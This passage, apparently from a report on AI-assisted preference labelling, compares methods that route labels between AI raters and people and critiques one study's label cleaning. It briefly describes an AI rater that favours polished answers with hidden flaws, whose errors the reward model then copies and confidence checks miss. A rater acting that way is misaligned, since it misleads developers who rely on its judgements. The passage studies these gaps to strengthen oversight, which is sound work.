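|---|---|---|
| AI rater only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI rater, plus people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI rater, plus people on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
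| People on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Selecting which pairs people labelled made their labels much more useful. In another test, the reward model's accuracy was about 75% after five rounds without any human labels, while the full method reached 87.7% on HH-RLHF.

However, Xu and colleagues took their "human" labels from the existing datasets instead of collecting new ones, and they cleaned them first. They trained a reward model on all the original labels, then reversed those that conflicted with its predictions, which was 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in the summaries. The 6–7% therefore contained information from the full set of human labels, which a developer starting from scratch would not have. The cleaning also removed choices that are hard for a reward model to learn, which probably favours a method that relies on one. The saving with real annotators could be much smaller.

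*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to predict how well a reward model would perform after training on a given mixture of human and AI labels, then looks for the mixture with the best prediction. This method targets the reward model's performance directly, so it doesn't rely on the assumption that correcting the most doubtful labels helps most.

Routing saves much less when a developer wants an unbiased measurement. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* combines human and AI judgements to estimate how often people prefer one model's answers to another's. This reduced the number of human judgements needed by up to 12.2% with an ordinary AI rater and 24.8% with one trained for the task. A developer can train on labels that contain some errors, but to get an unbiased estimate they need more human judgements to correct for the AI rater's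 biases.

Confidence scores and Xu and colleagues' method can miss systematic errors. If an AI rater regularly prefers polished answers with hidden flaws, the reward model learns the same preference. Its scores then match the wrong labels, so those labels aren't flagged for people to check. Xu and colleagues also ask people to check a sample of the labels that match, but the sample covers less than 0.1% of the data.

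A developer could reserve part of the budget for human judgements to check a larger random sample of the labels that the router accepts without human review. If 2% of those labels are wrong, a sample of 500 would include about ten errors, enough to look for a pattern. The people checking them would need enough time to find the flaws.
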